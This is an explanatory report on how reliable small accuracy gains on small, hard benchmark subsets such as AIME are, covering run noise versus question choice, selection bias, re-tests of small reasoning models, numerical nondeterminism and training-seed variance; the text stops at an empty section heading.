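# How reliable are accuracy gains reported on small, hard subsets of benchmarks?

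## What a score on a small fixed set of hard questions measures

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper from the group behind the mathematics testing platform MathArena, defines the term broadly as a collection of test items plus a procedure for scoring a model on them. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the items are often questions with known answers, and the score is the percentage the model answers correctly. Developers use these scores to compare models, and researchers use them to decide whether a new training or prompting method works.

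Many such decisions are based on a few dozen questions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, has become a common test of mathematical reasoning. *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes the 2024 edition as two exams of 15 problems each, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999 that a computer can grade. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a rise from 30% to 37% means two more correct answers. Those two answers may come from a better model, but they may also come from luck in a single run, the particular 30 problems, or the way somebody picked them.

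### Subsets, filters and solve rates

A fixed subset is a set of benchmark questions chosen once and reused for every model or method compared. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) contains a typical one. The researchers started with 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026, then removed 53 that overlapped with training data and two that overlapped with validation data, which left 80. Only two problems from 2022 and four from 2023 remained, so a model's 2022 score in a single run can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

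Other subsets depend on a difficulty filter, a rule that selects questions by how hard they are. The MathArena group built Apex by testing the leading models of August 2025 on problems from 2025 competitions and keeping the 12 that no model solved. A companion set, the Apex Shortlist, has 48 easier problems, on which those models scored roughly 50%, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). A filter can also select tasks of medium difficulty. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) keeps only tasks with a past pass rate between 30% and 70%.

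A question's difficulty for a particular model is measured by the model's solve rate, the probability that it answers the question correctly on one attempt. This probability can't be observed directly, so *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) estimates it from the share of correct answers among 50 samples per question. The average solve rate over all questions in a set is pass@1. Papers often estimate pass@1 from several attempts per question and label the result avg@8 or avg@16, after the number of attempts.

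A similar-looking label, pass@8, instead means the share of questions that the model solves at least once in eight attempts. The two measures can rank models differently. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), one trained model had a slightly lower average than its untrained version over 1,024 attempts per question on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, but it solved more of the questions at least once.

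### Three kinds of seed

Computers make random choices with a generator that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same choices. Chance enters an evaluation at more than one point, so "We used three seeds" can mean different things.

The subset seed determines which questions a researcher draws at random from a larger benchmark. Ndzomga drew random subsets with 100 different seeds, and the subsets varied a lot in how well they reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of AI agents. A contest such as AIME has no subset seed, but its organisers could have set 30 other equally suitable problems, and a model would have scored somewhat differently on them.

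A language model typically picks each next piece of text at random, weighted by probability, so two attempts at the same problem can end in different answers. Fixing the sampling seed makes these choices repeatable, which hides the variation without removing it. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this approach is brittle because it works only for exactly the same model. Giving two different models the same seed does not remove chance from a comparison between them.

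The training seed fixes random choices made during training, such as the order of the data, so a new training seed produces a different model. Sampling luck affects each question separately and partly cancels over a set, whereas a change of training seed can raise or lower the solve rates of many questions together. Wang therefore applies the simple formula for run-to-run noise only to sampling seeds.

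The "±" after a score is usually the standard deviation across seeds, which measures how much a single run's score varies when only the seed changes. *Residual Advantage* (2026), which averages three seeds with eight answers per problem, states that its "±" figure is neither a standard error nor a confidence interval. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. For an average of three independent runs, it is the standard deviation divided by √3, if the quantity being estimated is the model's long-run score on the same questions.

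### Why researchers use small, hard sets

One reason is cost, since an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools, can use several dollars of computation on one task. Ndzomga reports a median cost of $163 for one run over 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems. Sixteen runs would cost about $2,600. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents on nine benchmarks, cost roughly $40,000 with only one run per configuration. Some benchmarks are even more expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running the most expensive model once on SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $2,200.

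The other reason is that many of the easier tests have become too easy for current models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to its ceiling and their scores no longer separate them statistically. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) draws the same conclusion about GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and many classic tests of mathematics and coding. By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 97% on AIME. The best scores on Apex and its Shortlist had reached 80% and 94%, so scores were approaching the ceiling even on the filtered sets. The MathArena group still considers AIME useful for testing smaller models and measuring the effect of new methods, and most claims of a few points'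 gain come from such work.

Cutting a benchmark down to its hard questions restores room for improvement but makes the scores less precise. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with fewer questions separate the top models less well. Difficulty can make up for a small number of questions in the extreme case. Wang grants that a sample of one would be enough if a model solved an important open problem, because nobody does that by guessing. But once models solve some of the questions some of the time, a correct answer is no longer surprising and the ordinary statistics apply.

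### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model has probability p of answering each question correctly and the questions are independent draws. One answer, scored 1 or 0, then has variance p(1 − p). The average of n answers has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 30% accuracy, the standard error is 8.4 percentage points for 30 questions, 4.6 for 100 and 2.0 for 500. It shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. The conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. For a score of 30% on 30 questions, it runs from about 14% to 46%, but this range is rough because such a small sample calls for other kinds of interval.

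The formula assumes that the questions are a random draw from a large, unseen population of similar questions, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes explicit. The standard error then describes the distance between the observed score and the score the model would get on that whole population, so it is the wrong measure for a researcher who cares only about these 30 problems.

### Run noise and the choice of questions

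Miller, Wang, and Zhang and colleagues all divide the variance in two. Write pᵢ for the solve rate on question i and p for their average. Then:

p(1 − p) = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Var(pᵢ)

The first term on the right is run-to-run noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. The second is the variance of solve rates across questions, which matters because a different draw of questions would contain a different mix of easy and hard ones. The identity holds because the first term equals p minus the mean of pᵢ², the second equals the mean of pᵢ² minus p², and their sum is p − p². Dividing each term by n gives its contribution to the variance of the score.

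If a model always solves 5 of 30 questions, solves each of another 8 half the time and never solves the remaining 17, it gets 5 + 4 = 9 right on average, or 30%.

Only the 8 uncertain questions contribute run noise. Each has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 0.25, so the mean over all 30 questions is 2/30, or 0.067. Dividing by 30 and taking the square root gives a run-to-run standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points. The other part comes from the variation in pᵢ across questions. The mean of pᵢ² is (5 + 8 × 0.25)/30 = 0.233, and subtracting 0.3² leaves 0.143. Dividing by 30 and taking the square root again gives 6.9 points. Adding the two variances gives 22.2 + 47.8 = 70.0 squared points, and the square root is 8.4 points, the same as the simple formula gives.

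A run-to-run standard deviation of 4.7 points is large compared with the gains that papers report. If the same model takes this test twice, its second score will be higher by at least two questions, or 6.7 points, about 23% of the time, and a paper could report that difference as a gain from a new method.

Averaging over more sampling seeds helps, up to a limit:

| Runs averaged | Run noise (points) | Question choice (points) | Total (points) |
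|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The invented numbers are close to real ones. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) tested one trained model 128 times on each AIME 2024 problem and split the attempts into 16 batches of eight. The batch averages had a mean of 27.7% and a standard deviation of 2.0 points. If the attempts are independent, the standard deviation for a single run is about 5.7 points.

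The share of variance that comes from run noise depends on the model and the questions. It is two thirds in Miller's example, where solve rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, compared with about a third in the case above. Zhang and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 756 reasoning questions from the MuSR benchmark, and their figures imply a share of nearly three quarters. The model's best and worst runs were 8.3 points apart. Filters that favour medium difficulty raise this share. Ndzomga prefers such questions because, in a standard model from test theory, the information an attempt gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate, and this peaks at a solve rate of 50%. But p(1 − p) is also the variance of the attempt, so the questions that separate models best also have the most run noise.

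Confusing the two parts can make an estimate of uncertainty too high or too low. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) approximates the variance of an average over k attempts by p(1 − p)/(nk). Its advice to average many attempts is sound, since averages of 16 attempts on AIME 2025 still ranged over several points, and the researchers report averages of 128. But the formula overestimates run noise whenever questions differ in difficulty. In the worked example, it gives 8.4 points for one run instead of 4.7. It also falls far below the total uncertainty as k grows, because it shrinks to zero while the 6.9 points from the choice of questions remain. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way, as if each came from a new question.

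Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses, doesn't help either. At temperature zero the model always gives its most likely answer, so repeated runs no longer show run noise. In one of Miller's examples, with true-or-false questions, the spread between questions triples because each solve rate becomes 0 or 1. Wang found a similar tradeoff on CRUXEval, a coding benchmark. Most of the noise came from the choice of questions at a low temperature and from variation between runs at a high one, while the total stayed about the same.

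The evidence a claim needs depends on whether the claim is about the questions in the test or about similar questions in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the test's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Suppose two models with the run noise of the worked example each take the 30-question test ten times. The difference between their averages has a standard error of 2.1 points from run noise alone, so a gain of five points is decent evidence that the second model is better at these 30 problems. It is weaker evidence that the model is better at mathematics in general, because the whole gain may come from two or three problems that happen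 to suit that model. Comparing the models question by question removes the effect of the difficulty they share, but it doesn't rule out this possibility. NIST's *New Report* notes that in NIST's data on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

"Mathematics" is also broader than any population of questions that AIME could randomly sample. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes two ways a set can misrepresent its target. It can have the wrong proportions of easy and hard questions, or it can have few or no questions in some ranges of difficulty, so that a real improvement there goes undetected. Standard errors don't account for this mismatch between the set and its target.

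### Noise and selection bias

The errors discussed so far are noise, which can raise or lower a score and averages out over many repetitions. Selection bias shifts scores in one direction. It arises when the choice of questions, runs or results depends on the outcomes being reported. Suppose a researcher runs the model from the worked example ten times and reports the best run. The reported score will average 37%, seven points above the model's true 30%. Reporting the best of a hundred runs would inflate the score further.

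The choice of questions can also bias a comparison between models. When the MathArena group kept only problems that no tested model had solved, those models necessarily scored zero on the attempts used for selection, whatever their true solve rates. Comparing a newer model with those zeros would favour the newer model, since regression to the mean implies that the old models would also tend to do better on a second try. Removing problems that overlap with training data also changes which questions remain, but that rule does not depend on whether any model answered them correctly. Ndzomga's filter does depend on past results, but Ndzomga selected tasks for each test without using the results of the agent under test. Selecting them on the full data would have made the shortened benchmark look more accurate than it is.

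## AIME 2024: small reasoning models run again with ten sampling seeds

In early 2025, many research groups were trying to improve small reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. Many started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill-1.5B for short), a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its much larger model R1. The groups trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards the attempts it scores highly. Several groups reported large gains on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested many of the resulting models under one set of conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

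The developers had scored their models very differently. Oat-Zero's developers took one answer per question and cut it off after 3,000 tokens, the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time. DeepSeek averaged 64 answers per question and allowed 32,768 tokens. In the new test, DeepScaleR scored 37.0% on AIME 2024, down from the 43.1% its developers had reported. FastCuRL fell from 43.1% to 36.3%, and Open-RS3 from 46.7% to 29.7%.

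Luck does not explain all of these falls. FastCuRL's developers averaged 16 attempts per question, and Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten. With a single-run standard deviation of 4.3 points, the fall of 6.8 points is about four standard errors. Open-RS3's original 46.7% is exactly 14 questions out of 30, which looks like the result of a single run, although Hochlehnert and colleagues list 32 attempts per question for it. Even for a single run, that score is 3.7 standard deviations above the new average. A different set-up or the choice of a favourable run is a more likely explanation.

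### Twenty runs of nine models

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the sampling seed, to see how much a single run depends on luck. Six models had 1.5 billion parameters and three had 7 billion. Each took AIME 2024, the 40 questions of AMC 2023 (another American mathematics contest) and the 500 competition problems of MATH-500. Scores varied most on the two small sets, and the researchers reported a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 percentage points.

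The upper end of that range, 15 points, is too high for a standard deviation. The standard deviation across runs is largest when a model has a 50% chance of solving each question, and with 30 independent questions it is then √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In the paper's table of final results, the AIME 2024 standard deviations for R1-Distill-1.5B and the nine models derived from it range from 3.3 to 7.7 points. The 15 may be the difference between a high score and a low one. The smaller figures are also rough, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter.

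The researchers also studied how the noise shrinks when they average more runs. They call 30 runs a minimal standard in one place and recommend at least ten in another, but the number needed depends on the size of the gain. With a single-run standard deviation of 4.8 points, each model needs about 20 runs before a three-point difference equals two standard errors. A one-point difference needs about 180.

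### Ten-run averages and the spread of single runs

For the main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues used ten seeds on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, and three on the larger sets. They compare the new methods' gains on AIME 2024 with the spread of scores from the starting model, R1-Distill-1.5B. All the gains fall inside that spread, which they take as a sign that the new methods don't significantly outperform the starting model.

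This comparison uses the wrong yardstick. The spread shows where one run of R1-Distill-1.5B might land, whereas the gains are differences between averages of ten runs, which vary much less. If s₁ and s₂ are the single-run standard deviations of the two models, the standard error of the difference is:

standard error = √(s₁²/10 + s₂²/10)

Over ten seeds, R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and Open-RS2 averaged 31.3% with a standard deviation of 7.7. The standard error of the difference is √(4.8²/10 + 7.7²/10), or 2.9 points, so Open-RS2's gain of 2.6 points is 0.9 standard errors. DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points has a standard error of 2.6, which makes it 3.2 standard errors. Variation between runs is very unlikely to explain that gain, even though a single lucky run of the starting model could easily match DeepScaleR's average of 37%.

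| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Gain, in points (in standard errors) | AIME 2025 (%) | Gain, in points (in standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | – | 22.3 ± 5.2 | – |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 2.6 (0.9) | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 0.4 (0.2) |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 6.0 (2.6) | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 1.7 (0.7) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 7.6 (3.7) | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 4.7 (2.3) |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 8.3 (3.2) | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 8.0 (3.7) |

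In the body of the paper, Hochlehnert and colleagues call DeepScaleR's improvements robust and significant, which contradicts the message of their figure. They say that STILL-3 showed no significant improvement. On AIME 2024 alone, STILL-3's gain of 2.6 standard errors would be significant by the usual test, but the researchers compared nine derived models with the same starting model, and a gain that large is more likely to arise by chance in nine comparisons than in one. After a standard correction for nine tests, STILL-3's gain is no longer significant at the 5% level, while FastCuRL's and DeepScaleR's still are.

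A paper that reports single runs should be judged against how much single runs vary. If R1-Distill-1.5B and DeepScaleR were each run once, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 8.2 points. DeepScaleR would score lower about 15% of the time, despite a true advantage of about eight points on these questions.

All these standard errors cover run noise only, so they apply to the problems in the test and not to similar problems in general.

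### A second exam

AIME 2025 has 30 new problems, and models released before the exam took place in February 2025 could not have trained on them. DeepScaleR gained 8.0 points there, almost the same as on the 2024 exam. Its average gain over both exams is nearly five standard errors. On OlympiadBench, a larger set of olympiad problems, DeepScaleR scored 55.5% and the starting model scored 52.4%. Luck in the runs or in the choice of problems seems unlikely to have produced all of these results.

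For most of the other models, the gain was smaller on the 2025 exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the training, or the choices its developers made, suited one test too closely. They name FastCuRL and II-Thought, another model derived from R1-Distill-1.5B. But noise can easily make the same underlying gain significant on one exam and insignificant on the other. Between the exams, FastCuRL's gain shrank by 2.9 points (standard error 2.9) and II-Thought's by 1.6 points (standard error 3.2), so neither change is evidence of overfitting. FastCuRL also did slightly better than DeepScaleR on AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, so the contrast between those two models is weaker than the paper suggests.

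The case is much stronger for models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. One of them, LIMR, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, ten points above its starting model, but only 7.8% on AIME 2025, slightly below the starting model's 8.7%. The two changes differ by 10.9 points, or nearly five standard errors. Oat-Zero's 7B version gained 7.3 points on the 2024 exam and 0.1 on the 2025 exam, a difference of more than three standard errors.

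Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen the 2024 problems. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tested this by giving the model the first part of each question and having it write the rest. Given at most 60% of the text, the model completed 30% of the AIME 2024 questions word for word and none of the AIME 2025 questions. Further training may have made it better at recalling the 2024 problems. Memory may not explain the whole gap, though, because the 2025 exam was also harder for these models, leaving fewer problems that a modest improvement could help them solve.

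### Temperature, hardware and token limits

Each model's score also depended on settings unrelated to its training. When Hochlehnert and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, accuracy varied by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which restricts the model to the most likely tokens at each step, moved scores by up to 8 points. Lower temperatures made the scores more repeatable but also reduced them.

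The researchers therefore advise tuning these settings separately for each model. This is fair as long as the starting model gets as much tuning as the new one, but tuning on the test questions themselves can inflate the score. If a developer tries 11 equally good temperatures on AIME with ten runs each, the best of the 11 averages will still exceed the model's true score by about 2.4 points.

The same models also got noticeably different scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 when run on different computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. The effect of the evaluation software is less certain. The researchers compared two programs, LightEval and Evalchemy, using three seeds. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% under both, while the 7B model S1.1 scored 22.2% under one and 17.7% under the other. That gap is four correct answers out of 90, or about 1.7 standard errors based on S1.1's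 standard deviation in the main table, so it may be only noise between runs.

A low token limit can cut reasoning models off before they reach an answer. It can also distort comparisons, because if a training method makes a model write less, more of its answers will finish within the limit and its accuracy will rise even if it reasons no better. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens for most models and 4,096 for those based on Qwen2.5-Math.

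Based on these experiments, the researchers recommend using at least ten seeds on small sets and reporting the mean and standard deviation. They also recommend tuning the settings for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks, allowing enough tokens, using the prompt format the model expects, and checking answers with software that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. They ask developers to publish their code, prompts and model outputs, as the researchers did. The outputs are the most useful of these for checking a claimed gain, because they show which questions changed from wrong to right.

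### Why the same seed can give different answers

Neither fixing the seed nor setting the temperature to zero is enough to make a run repeatable in practice, though either should be in theory. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to rounding.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Language models often use a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. In this format, 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 can add up to two different totals. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 + 0.0016 instead gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

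The order of additions inside a graphics processor (GPU) depends on the type of GPU, how many GPUs share the work and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). The rounding errors are usually harmless, but sometimes two tokens are almost equally likely and a tiny error decides between them. In one of the paper's examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once a single token differs, the rest of the answer can change too, and reasoning models write thousands of tokens in which this can happen.

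Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. These are the standard deviations of their AIME 2024 scores, in percentage points:

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

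FP16 is a more precise 16-bit format, and FP32 uses 32 bits. The first two models are reasoning models and the last two are not. For comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.3 points for the first model with ordinary random sampling. Its score at temperature zero in BF16 was therefore at least as unstable as a single sampled run. Readers can't see this instability when a paper reports one such score as deterministic. On the 500-question MATH-500, the standard deviation for the same model was only about one point.

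Rounding matters most when an evaluator relies on one run at temperature zero, and it seems to add little variation once the evaluator averages many sampled answers. Yuan and colleagues argue that it also makes these averages less reliable, but their figures give little support for this. They averaged 16 runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 on each of six set-ups, and the standard deviation of the averages was 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs, it was 0.4 in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32, so the more precise format had the larger spread. Single runs ordinarily vary with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, which would by itself give the averages a standard deviation of about 1.6 points with 16 runs and 0.8 with 64.

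People who use a model through a company's online service can't avoid the problem by keeping their own settings fixed. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines, which found that server load is the main cause of such differences. The number of other customers affects the batch size, which affects the rounding. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can use FP32, but this roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They can also use software that keeps the order of operations the same whatever the batch size. LMSYS, which develops one such system, reports an average slowdown of about 34% in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Exact repetition helps researchers find bugs and check another group's work, but it doesn't reduce run noise.

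*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) examined the same instability beyond mathematics, on six tasks that included coding, science questions and HotpotQA. It tested 12 models and, separately, ten reasoning strategies on a single model, GPT-4.1 Nano. These strategies are procedures such as searching through several lines of thought before answering. Each configuration ran 30 times on each task. On HotpotQA, the best strategy beat its closest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so comparing single runs would have misranked or tied them almost a quarter of the time. If scores are roughly normally distributed, comparing averages of ten runs would rank them correctly about 99% of the time.

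Potatmitis and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in their tests, and in several cases increased it. They don't identify the cause. Many of their models ran on commercial services, and some of the strategies involve random choices of their own, so rounding is only one possible cause.

They also split the variation in scores on individual questions by source. About three quarters came from differences between tasks, questions and systems, and from how these combine. Only about 1% came from effects that raised or lowered the scores of an entire run. They describe the remaining quarter as unexplained, but much of it is probably ordinary run noise, which affects each question separately.

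### Starting models scored too low

More seeds can't correct a comparison in which the starting model was tested under poor conditions. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025) that this had happened in most of seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared the starting scores in each paper with scores from the models' developers or from the study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which Prabhu co-wrote. They did not run the models again.

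Their first example is *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper which found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly on MATH-500 even when the training program handed out rewards at random. The paper's starting score was 49.4%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model. Run noise on 500 questions is about two points at most, so the gap of 15 points must come from the set-up. Measured from the higher starting score, the gains look very different:

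| What the training rewarded | Reported gain (points) | Implied final score (%) | Gain over 64.3% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the right format | 16.4 | 65.8 | 1.5 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Wrong answers | 24.6 | 74.0 | 9.7 |
| Answers matching the majority | 26.5 | 75.9 | 11.6 |
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78.2 | 13.9 |

Graphcore Research made nearly the same adjustment in *Spurious Rewards*, its summary of the paper, and concluded that several of the gains almost disappear, though some of the improvement remains.

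*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) is a second case. It reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0% to 73.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the starting model at 51.7%, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9. Their figure is also unreliable, because its standard deviation over three runs was 5.5 points, more than twice what sampling alone could plausibly produce on 500 questions. Something that affected many answers at once probably differed between the runs.

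The one-example study had tested one explanation, that the untrained model solved problems but failed to put its answers in the box that the grading program checks. Having another language model search for correct answers anywhere in the text barely changed the scores. The study also found that up to about 40% of the answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 were repetitive, compared with about 2% for a Llama model. Training that stops a model from repeating itself will raise its score, and better sampling settings might have some of the same effect without training.

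A reader of the post by Chandak and colleagues on the forum LessWrong reasonably objected that the 64.3% came from a different evaluation set-up, which might have added 15 points to the trained models as well. In that case the gains would be as large as reported. The reader also pointed out that Alibaba's own *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B only 55.4% on MATH, which makes 49% believable. Chandak and colleagues answered that the 55.4% is for the full MATH set, not MATH-500, and that two other papers had reported 64.8% and 63.6% on MATH-500. They conceded that testing every model again on one set-up would be better, but said that as far as they knew the papers' trained models had not been released. They reduced their claim to the question of whether training has improved a model's reasoning if different settings can raise its accuracy as much.

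The last column of the table therefore corrects only the starting score. It would be the true gain if the better set-up did not change the trained models' scores. That may be roughly right if training mainly taught the models to cope with an awkward prompt, but confirming it requires testing them before and after training under both prompts.

The *Spurious Rewards* team responded with new experiments in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. They agree that the starting model's scores vary from paper to paper because it is so sensitive to the prompt. Adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the standard Qwen prompt. It also did better than the prompt used by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The team says its results hold across several prompts, and the version of *Spurious Rewards* published at ICML in 2026 still reports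 a gain of 21.4 points from random rewards.

The placeholder result supports Chandak and colleagues, because nonsense text gave almost as large a gain as training with random rewards, without any training. It also fits the original paper's interpretation that training with uninformative rewards brings out abilities the model already had. Neither side's evidence supports the idea that random rewards taught the model new mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (AAAI 2026) tested this idea on newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Accurate rewards produced steady improvements beyond the starting model's abilities, but random and incorrect rewards did not.

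### AIME in 2026

Small models have improved quickly on AIME, as have the leading models, which now score close to 100%. *AgentMath* (2025) lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at 39.7% on AIME 2025, close to the 39.0% that Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured. A newer model of the same size, which can run code as it works, scored 79.8%. Run noise can't plausibly explain a 40-point difference. But the closest competitor scored 78.2%, and that 1.6-point gap is probably little more than one standard error, even though the scores are averages of 32 attempts per question.

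The MathArena group now reports results for the strongest models on harder sets such as Apex, but papers on new training methods still use the 2024 exam. *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) samples eight answers to each of the same 30 problems. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of about five points, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 2.5 points, so gains of less than about five points remain doubtful. The researchers also report results on 674 OlympiadBench problems, where noise is much smaller.

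Papers still vary in how fully they report repeated runs. *MGE-PO* (2026), also from October, averages its AIME 2024 and 2025 scores over repeated runs, but its appendix states that the number of runs and their seeds are unreported, so readers can't calculate a standard error from the scores. The appendix also states that each of the main models comes from a single training run. Using more sampling seeds can't show how much the result would change if the researchers trained the model again.

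## Training seeds and subset draws: how far one choice moves a score

Repeating a training run to check its result takes as much computing as the original run, so researchers often skip it or leave it until late. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) left it late in the project they describe in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, where they fine-tuned language models (trained existing models further) to reason in Greek. Accuracy hardly changed, so for several weeks they blamed the training data, built five new versions of it and interpreted the differences between the results. Then they trained one configuration of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B three times, changing only the training seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the parameters added for fine-tuning.

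| Training seed | Overall score (%) | Logic score (%) | Answers without the requested final line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3 |

The overall scores spanned 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. No change to the data or the training method had moved the score that far, and the researchers withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. Each model answered the same 1,000 Greek questions at temperature zero, so neither the sampling seed nor the choice of questions can explain the spread. Rounding errors probably added little on a test of this size. The usual error bar, which the researchers put at ±3.4 points, does not measure this variation because it covers only the choice of questions.

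The range of three runs is only a rough measure of how much scores vary. If the standard deviation of a single run is 4.4 points, the difference between two versions of a model, each trained once, has a standard deviation of 4.4 × √2, or 6.2 points. The project's largest effect in such a comparison was 6.3 points, so the researchers were right to withdraw it, though the true effect may not be zero. Three runs also give an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. At the lower end, 6.3 points would be nearly two standard errors from zero.

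Kirouane and Petrocheilos also worked out how many runs they would have needed. If s is the standard deviation across seeds and d is the true difference, the number of training runs for each version is roughly:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × s / d)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 1.28 to a 90% chance of detecting the difference. With s = 4.4, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per version and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40, both more than they could run.

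One effect on accuracy did hold up, because it rested on 15 separately trained models. Six models trained only on examples with written-out reasoning averaged 73.6%, and nine that went through a second phase with ordinary conversations averaged 66.7%. The reasoning-only model scored higher in 52 of the 54 pairs, and a random split of the 15 models would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand. However, the models also used different versions of the data. When the researchers compared only models with the same version, there were 16 ways to assign the training labels, and the actual assignment gave the second-largest gap, so p = 0.125. That test had almost no power, since even the largest gap would have given p = 0.0625. The effect is plausible but needs a replication that balances data versions across the two groups.

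### Why one seed scored so low

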